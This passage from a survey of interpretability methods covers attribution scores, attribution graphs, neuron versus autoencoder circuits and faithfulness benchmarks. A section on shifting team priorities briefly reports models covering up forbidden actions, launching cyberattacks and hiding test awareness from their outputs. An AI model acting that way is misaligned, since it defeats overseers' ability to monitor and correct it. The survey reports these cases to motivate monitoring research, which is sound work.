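score = (v − v′) × (1/n) Σᵢ ∂m/∂v, computed at v′ + (i/n)(v − v′)

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 4 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent". With four steps, the method computes the slope of the metric at activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the slopes are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, they average 0.3, so the score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The gradient on the original prompt alone would give 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The researchers average each feature's score over a few hundred pairs and keep the features with the highest scores.

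Autoencoders do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and the missing part may affect the model's answer, so Marks and colleagues treated the reconstruction error as another node. If the true activations are (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (2.8, 3.5), the error node holds the remaining (0.2, 0.5), and the features and the error together equal the true activations. An error node receives a score like any other node and joins the circuit if its score is high enough. Including error nodes keeps the circuit accurate, but nobody knows what they represent, so a circuit that depends on several of them explains less than it seems to.

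Researchers then apply mean ablation to everything outside the circuit and compute its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Here "empty" is the metric after ablating every node. If the metric is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty one and 4.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. A second measure applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed. It should be close to 0, because a high value means the circuit left out parts that can do the same job.

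### A replacement for every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to go from a set of important features to a map of how they affect one another. They worked at Anthropic and studied a small model with 18 layers, along with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the company had released. Their method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

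ŷ(ℓ) = Σ V(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where a(k) holds the activations of the features at layer k, V(k→ℓ) is a learned matrix, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, a concept that several MLPs add to the stream would need a separate feature each time. A cross-layer feature can do this work alone, which makes the graphs much simpler. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku, but only about a hundred were active at each token.

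In what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model, the transcoder's predictions replace all the MLPs. For the small model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The mismatches arose partly because errors in early layers affect the later ones. To exclude easy prompts, they tested only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text may well be better.

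To explain a particular answer, they therefore build a local replacement model for that prompt alone, with two further changes:

1. They add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token position, as a constant.
2. They fix the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation at the values from the original model's run.

The local model now reproduces every MLP output and every logit of the original on that prompt. The second change is the same stop-gradient treatment that RelP uses for normalisation. The RelP paper also lists this treatment for attention but does not test it there.

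### One target and its incoming edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. An edge runs from a source s to a target t, and its score is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation. The weight w adds up every linear route from the source to the target, either directly along the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. A program finds the weights by running a backward pass from the target with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation divisors.

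Take a feature that makes the model more likely to complete an acronym with "DAG". Suppose its incoming edges are:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for "Digital" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature for "Analytics" | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | −0.3 |

The total is 2.0 × 0.5 + 3.0 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.6. This is the input to the target feature's activation function, a JumpReLU, which leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If the threshold is 1, its activation is 1.6.

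The edge score in an attribution graph is activation times gradient, the formula that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied to hidden neurons in 2018. Olah co-wrote both that article and the attribution graph paper by Ameisen and colleagues. But Ameisen and colleagues credit the core of their method to 2024 work on transcoders by Dunefsky and colleagues, so the shared formula and author do not prove that the method came directly from the 2018 article.

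Unlike in 2018, the formula is exact here. With everything else fixed, the target's input is a weighted sum, so there are no joint effects to divide among the features. Setting the "Digital" feature to zero lowers the total by exactly 1.0, and removing both features lowers it by 1.9, in either order. With a baseline of zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values would all give the same 1.0 and 0.9. Ancona and colleagues had proved that the methods they studied match the effect of every removal only if the model is linear, and Ameisen and colleagues constructed a model that meets this condition for each edge. Zero is also a more natural baseline here than for most activations, because a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens.

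The edge scores stop being exact at the threshold. Without the "Digital" feature, the target's input is 0.6, which is below 1, so its activation falls from 1.6 to 0. An effect that passes through several features can therefore differ from the one calculated from the edge scores along its path.

### What the replacement leaves unproved

A replacement model can match the original model's output without working the same way. Suppose part of the original computes x², which the transcoder approximates as 1.5x. At x = 2 the original gives 4 and the transcoder gives 3, so the error node supplies the missing 1. The outputs now match, and the edge from x has a score of 3. But if x falls to 0, the original's output drops by 4, to 0, while the replacement's drops by only 3, to 1, because the error stays at 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function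 at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Fixing the attention weights creates a larger gap. The graph shows what information an attention head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. In the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph shows almost no effect of the word "National" on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influences where the model attends, which their method cannot show.

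### From millions of edges to a readable diagram

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges that have the most influence on the output, directly or through other nodes. With the default settings, it removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

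The researchers then grouped similar features by hand. In the acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so they treated the three as one unit. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could handle every case. The simplified diagrams in the paper therefore depend on people's judgement about what the features mean and which belong together, and another researcher might draw the same graph differently.

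The finished diagram for the acronym shows three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying the word's first letter in the right position, and these activate a feature for saying "DAG".

### Checks on the original model

The researchers can test each diagram's predictions in the original model. They usually multiply the activations of a group of features by −1, add the resulting change to the MLP outputs and see how other features and the model's answer change.

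For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph showed one path from the words "plays" and "sport" that raises the scores of sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan" that raises the score of basketball. Suppressing the features on either path greatly affected the answer but had much less effect on the features on the other path, which is consistent with the two paths running in parallel.

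The most detailed example is the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. On the last-digit path, some features respond to the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Later features depend on this intermediate step. Without it, a feature for "the sum is 5" would read the two digits directly, and its input would be one term for each digit, added together. The feature would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but the inputs for those two pairs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both positive, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would also fire for a wrong sum.

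When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The experiment is therefore better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how the model computes the last digit. An input score could show that the 6 and the 9 matter, but it would not reveal either path.

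Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of such interventions generally matched the graphs, with some deviations. This evidence is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. In the acronym example, they chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect on the answer. They also kept the attention weights at their original values during the interventions, so the tests could reveal errors in the transcoder but not errors caused by fixing attention.

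The method also fails often. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

### From one prompt to many

Like a saliency map, an attribution graph explains a single output. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold for every prompt, like the weights studied in *Zoom In*. They multiplied the directions in which one feature writes by the direction in which another reads, and called the result a virtual weight. But millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. When they listed the largest virtual weights for a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

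Many of these connections never matter, because the two features are never active together. The researchers therefore weight each connection by how strongly the source i is active when the target j is active:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

Suppose a target feature has an activation of 1 on two tokens out of ten and is inactive on the rest, and the source feature has an activation of 4 on those same two tokens. The average product of their activations is 0.8, and the target's average activation is 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives 4, so a virtual weight of 0.05 becomes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. A virtual weight of 2 between features that are never active on the same token becomes 0.

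The adjusted list for the game feature was much easier to interpret. But some tiny weights became important only because their features often occur together, which makes the measure more like a correlation. The measure also handles inhibition poorly, since a feature that switches another one off is rarely active at the same time as that feature.

### Circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method would also work with plain neurons, but that cross-layer transcoders gave simpler and clearer circuits, which justified the resources needed to train them. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual comparison and found circuits of neurons as small and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. This result challenged the belief that neuron circuits are less sparse.

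The first change was to what researchers counted as a neuron. An MLP multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had scored the individual numbers in that output vector. But one active neuron changes nearly all of those numbers, so a circuit may need thousands of them to capture a single neuron's effect. When Arora and colleagues scored the activations before the multiplication, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller.

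The second change Arora and colleagues made was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, which they and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had developed independently at the same time. With ten-step integrated gradients, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on the subject-verb benchmark. RelP helped autoencoder features only slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the residual stream. So part of the apparent advantage of learned features had come from noise in integrated gradients.

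Neurons are also practical to use because they require no auxiliary network, leave no reconstruction error and exist at every stage of a model's training. Arora and colleagues then traced a question that requires getting from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, a task from Anthropic's companion paper. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps and changed the model's answer by altering them. However, a small circuit may still be hard to read. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, so the result provides little evidence about how many neurons a complicated answer would need.

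### "Already clean"

Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that neurons are readable too. A neuron "pole" is one sign of the neuron's activation, so a neuron that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative has two. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

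Cammarata also reinterpreted the original evidence for superposition. According to Cammarata, no later neuron in InceptionV1 recovers the information about cars that had seemed to be stored across neurons for dogs. The hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layers came from problems with its architecture. After ordinary improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix meanings started with one meaning and gradually extended to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

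Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then examined what makes each neuron fire and what its output does, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others.

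AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to predict when each neuron would fire. The second model was right 95% of the time in distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is a fairly easy test. Simulating the strength of a neuron's strong activations, token by token, is much harder. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

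Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached similar conclusions two weeks later. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist), and in both cases it adds the token "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

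Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which averages gradients over many token positions to find which concepts an intermediate activation represents (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, October 2026). A newer version computes those gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

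### Objections and the case for learned features

One reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), disputed the claim of sparsity, pointing out that Goodfire's figures came from one model and left out its shared expert, a block of neurons that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

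inneratom-ai then tested 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This does not contradict the claim that each neuron is readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But it does mean that a complete account of one prediction involves a huge number of neurons, far more than the 200 that explain the choice between "is" and "are".

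The choice of test data could matter as well. testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but noted that mechanistic interpretability was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. An average over ordinary text could miss such behaviour. If a neuron's weak activations matter on one prompt in 10,000, setting them to zero barely changes the average loss, even if that prompt is the one a safety researcher cares about.

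Neither reply is an argument for learned features themselves. The better argument for them is that neurons exist only inside MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Goodfire about neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. But Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. If that is right, researchers who want to read the residual stream still need something like a sparse autoencoder.

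Learned features may also help with attention, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes transcoders for GPT-2 that replace the attention computations as well as the MLPs. Two of them learn features for the queries and keys that decide where each head attends. Anthropic has kept using autoencoders, and the June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool".

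The evidence now favours trying neurons first for questions about MLPs, because they take little compute to use, are exact, and are more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. The dispute between neurons and learned features matters less for attribution itself, because both sides score their units in much the same way. Arora and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by a gradient computed with the nonlinear parts held constant, as Ameisen and colleagues do for transcoder features.

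### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

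Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to monitor models from the inside. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to notice problems, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Models have also caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to explain such behavior without waiting for a complete map of the network.

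Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith, Nanda, Conmy, Kramár and four others, described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. Nanda, Conmy and Kramár had all earlier worked on attribution patching.

One of Anthropic's newer methods uses neither components nor scores. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but its output did not mention it. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true or readable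 descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

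## Testing whether scores and circuits are faithful

A set of attribution scores, or a circuit, is a claim about what a model relies on. Researchers usually test such claims by changing the model's inputs or activations and checking whether the output responds as predicted. Those who scored pixels and words had most of their tests by 2019, and each now has a rough counterpart for a model's internals:

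| Test of input scores | Counterpart for internals |
|---|---|
| Remove the highest-scoring inputs (deletion, comprehensiveness) | Ablate the circuit and keep the rest |
| Keep only the highest-scoring inputs (insertion, sufficiency) | Keep the circuit and ablate the rest |
| Area under the deletion or insertion curve | Area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size |
| Retrain without the highest-scoring pixels | Train a network that cannot rely on selective neurons |
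| Compute maps for a network with random weights | Train sparse autoencoders on a network with random weights |

### Deletion and insertion curves

In 2018, people still mostly judged saliency maps by whether they made sense to a human, for example by checking that the brightest point fell inside a box drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected in *RISE* that a classifier might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that highlighted the road would then be correct but fail the test. They proposed two tests that need no human judgement.

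The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. Suppose the probability starts at 0.8 and a researcher removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map, the probability falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an area under the curve of 0.175. With another, it falls to 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, for an area of 0.45. The first map is better because its highest-scoring pixels mattered more. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

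Both tests depend on what replaces a missing pixel, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different replacement for each. For insertion, they used a blurred canvas, because an oval patch restored to a plain canvas has sharp edges that might make the classifier predict "balloon". For deletion, they used a constant value, because blurring a small region left enough information for a good classifier to fill in the rest.

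The deletion test also favours sharp maps, while the insertion test favours spread-out ones, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). This could explain why RISE led on insertion while the paper's own method led on deletion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because it starts from the real image, although deletion also ends with an empty image.

### Retraining after removal

A classifier's accuracy can fall after pixels are deleted because the image has lost information or because the classifier was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated the two causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in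 the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the drop to 0.5% came mainly from the unfamiliar look of the images.

Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore adds a training step:

1. Score the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

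Removing the pixels a good ranking puts first should sharply lower the retrained network's accuracy, because the network needs them. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method, dataset and percentage of pixels removed. On all three datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse, although all three had seemed to work without retraining. Two other methods did far better than random. Both computed gradient maps for 15 noisy copies of an image. One then averaged the squares of each pixel's values, and the other took their variance.

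However, a retrained network can use different inputs from the original. Suppose two inputs are always equal and a network uses only the first. Correct scores would give the first input all the credit. But a new network trained without that input would learn to use the second, so its accuracy would not change and the correct scores would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and tested removing several percentages of the inputs partly to catch the point at which the last copy of the information disappears.

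Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. The two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, which leaves few similar pixels nearby to fill the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the scores, and that a ranking based on ROAR alone can mislead. ROAR is good evidence of where a dataset's information lies, but weaker evidence of which pixels a particular network used.

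### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They distinguished a plausible explanation, which agrees with people's markings, from a faithful one, which picks out what the model actually used. To measure faithfulness they removed the selected words r from a text x, then tried those words alone:

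comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. If m is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the selected words and 0.8 for those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency value is better. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

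Scores that agreed with human judgment were not always faithful to the model. On reports of medical trials, attention weights matched the words people had marked far better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words with the most attention did not lower the model's confidence, while removing those with the largest gradients lowered it slightly, by 0.046.

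Researchers can also raise these numbers without improving the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) made a model detect when words were missing from the text and answer differently in those cases. This raised the comprehensiveness of gradient scores on a set of yes-or-no questions from 0.03 to 0.73, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.4. Ordinary models contain no such detector, but their training does not control how they respond to text with missing words, or how they behave when parts of the network are ablated.

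### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, researchers keep its components and ablate the others, which is like running a model on only the selected words. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set three requirements for its circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The first was faithfulness, meaning that the circuit should do the task about as well as the full model. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so the paper reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

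Later studies often use the normalised score that Marks and colleagues used for sparse feature circuits, (circuit − empty) / (full − empty). If the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 2.7 for the circuit and 0.4 for the empty circuit, the score is 2.3 / 2.6 = 0.88. With a different ablation, the same circuit might give 2.0 and the empty circuit −1.0, so the score would be 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. This dependence on the choice of ablation is the problem that Miller and colleagues found.

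**Completeness** is meant to catch parts that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues saw the need for it when they removed all the name mover heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A circuit C is complete if it still behaves like the full model M after the same components K have been removed from both:

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) | should be small for every K in C

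where F is the average logit difference. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either alone gives a logit difference of 3. A circuit with only the first route is perfectly faithful. But removing that route leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 3, so the circuit is incomplete.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads. They then searched for larger gaps by building the subset K one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test. Most of the subsets that revealed this failure had no obvious meaning.

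**Minimality** requires that removing each component changes the result in at least one case, which may be after other components have been removed. In the example, removing one route changes nothing while the other remains, but removing it after the other is gone lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so both belong in the circuit. All 26 heads passed this test, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

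Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the more detailed explanation. The simpler circuit was less complete in tests on random subsets, but the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

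### The MIB benchmark

Different studies used different prompts, ablations and circuit sizes, so their results were hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built *MIB* in 2025 to standardize these choices. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with matched alternatives for activation patching. A private test set for the indirect-object task uses names absent from the public data, so a method cannot do well just by fitting particular names.

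Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark plots normalised faithfulness against circuit size, then computes the area under the curve, where higher is better, and the area between the curve and 1, where zero is best. If a method's circuits score 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the first area is 1.0, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. The second area is 0.5, which shows that the method's circuits do not match the model.

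The table gives the second area for three combinations of task and model. The "known circuit" column comes from a model that researchers trained to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they already knew. This column shows how well each method ranks that circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
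|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, one layer at a time | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Trained switches on edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

Gradient-based methods did well, and EAP-IG had the best average in both areas. Plain edge attribution patching was often close behind and did best on the difficult science questions. Scoring whole components instead of edges worked much worse, probably because adding one component to a circuit brings in all its outgoing edges.

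Exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen and on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests two reasons: exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, which only imperfectly predicts the effect of removing many at once. The second reason also applies to attribution patching, so the smaller sample may matter more. A more accurate estimate of the effect of single patches does not guarantee a better circuit.

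The benchmark also favours methods that find circuits with the same ablation it uses to test them. It patches in activations from matched prompts, and methods that did the same scored best. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 with matched prompts and 0.29 with mean ablation (lower is better).

The areas depend little on very small circuits, which matter most to people who want to read a circuit. Seven of the ten sizes contain 10% of the edges or fewer, but together they cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits did nothing until they had 5% of the edges would lose only about 0.05 of area.

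A second part of *MIB* tests claims about what an activation represents. For example, a researcher may claim that certain directions in the residual stream represent whether to carry the one in an addition. To test this, *MIB* runs the model on "17+25", which needs a carry, but replaces the values along those directions with the values from a run on "30+47", which does not. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

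In Llama-3.1 8B, directions trained for this purpose gave the predicted answer 54% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 47% for selected individual numbers from the residual stream and 38% for selected sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder features also did no better than the raw numbers on the science questions. The trained directions had an advantage because their training used the hypothesis under test.

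### Circuits that change with the prompts

A good faithfulness score on one set of prompts does not show that a researcher would find the same circuit again. Méloux and colleagues (2026) treated a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate, which should come with a measure of its variability. They reran EAP-IG with new samples of prompts, paraphrased prompts, different settings and added noise, and the resulting circuits varied considerably in structure. Zhang and Wang cite this work as evidence that circuits are unstable when prompts or settings change.

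This instability can have two causes. If two runs each select 100 edges and share 60 of them, the other 40 in each run may be noise, or they may be interchangeable parts of a redundant network, in which case both circuits are correct but incomplete. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on *MIB*, suggests that noise is at least part of the problem. Two of the most effective strategies were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

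Small changes to the task can also change a circuit's faithfulness score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges on several versions of the indirect-object task. A circuit that edge attribution patching found on the standard two-person prompts had a faithfulness of −0.62 on prompts with three people, but it scored only 0.07 even on the standard prompts. A circuit found on prompts with filler text did better on the standard prompts, scoring 0.33. The low scores may therefore reflect poor circuits as much as a real difference in how the model handles the prompts.

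Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests of whether it preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to it, and whether every part of it is needed. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests can therefore identify a real circuit, and most of the discovered circuits were only approximations of one.

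### Random weights again

Adebayo and colleagues had rejected some saliency methods because the maps hardly changed when they randomised the network's weights. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, then used a language model to label the resulting features and score how well the labels fitted. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

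One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. Each token starts with its own vector, and random layers do not erase the differences between these vectors. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that fires only on the word "river", and this feature will get a clear and accurate label. Similarly, a random image filter still responds to the edges in a photograph.

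This result means that an easily labelled feature is not evidence of anything the model learned. Autoencoder features of trained models may still be meaningful, since a trained model also has to represent which words it has read. Researchers who use such features to explain a model's behaviour need either a comparison with a random network or an intervention that changes the behaviour as the label predicts.

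### Does mechanistic work repeat the failures of saliency research?

In 2020, the year the Circuits thread began, Morcos and Leavitt, two researchers at Facebook, argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that work on saliency methods and single neurons relied too much on appealing pictures and too little on measurements and falsifiable hypotheses. They included the work of Olah's group among the single-neuron studies.

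The image that most activates a neuron can mislead in the same way as a saliency map. For example, a neuron that responds to random static may have a plain grey square as its computed "ideal" image, because grey is the average of all static. A neuron's apparent speciality may also contribute little to the network's performance. In one study, removing neurons that responded strongly to particular classes did no more harm than removing less selective ones. In another, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected a language model's ability to detect sentiment.

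Morcos and Leavitt did not think ablation was enough to settle such questions, because a network trained with a neuron present may depend on it even if it could have learned to do without it. In a separate study, they trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that favour particular classes. These classifiers worked about as well as those trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. Like ROAR, this shows what a new network can do without something, but not whether an existing network uses its selective neurons, which is the kind of claim made about a circuit.

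Researchers can test both input scores and claims about internal steps by intervention, as the deletion test does for input scores, but a claim about internal steps yields more predictions to test. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a new kind of mistake. Since the circuit finds the right name by excluding the one that occurs twice, repeating both names should make the model err more often. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening mention of John and Mary and the clause about John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. On such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

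The reply is strong in cases like this, where the explanation predicts a result that the researchers did not use in finding the explanation. The "17+25" test is similar. The predicted answer, 32, is wrong for the original question, and an intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce it. Still, Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found the confusing prompts without knowing the circuit.

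The reply is much weaker when the intervention only measures how much of the output a circuit preserves. Two different circuits can pass such a test, as the simpler indirect-object circuit did. The ablated network may also be in a state that no prompt produces, the same objection Hooker and colleagues raised against deleting pixels. Retraining would remove the unfamiliar state, but it would also replace the network the circuit is supposed to explain. The reply does not apply when researchers only label features without intervening, as with many autoencoder features.

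Morcos and Leavitt also asked whether explanations help people. They cited one study in which saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of what a model would answer, and another in which the improvement was small. Zhang and colleagues describe human evaluation as a possible gold standard for attribution to both inputs and components, though it is slow and open to bias. None of the circuit tests described above involves human users, so a circuit can pass all of them without helping people predict what the model will do.

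## Software for scoring and intervening on network internals

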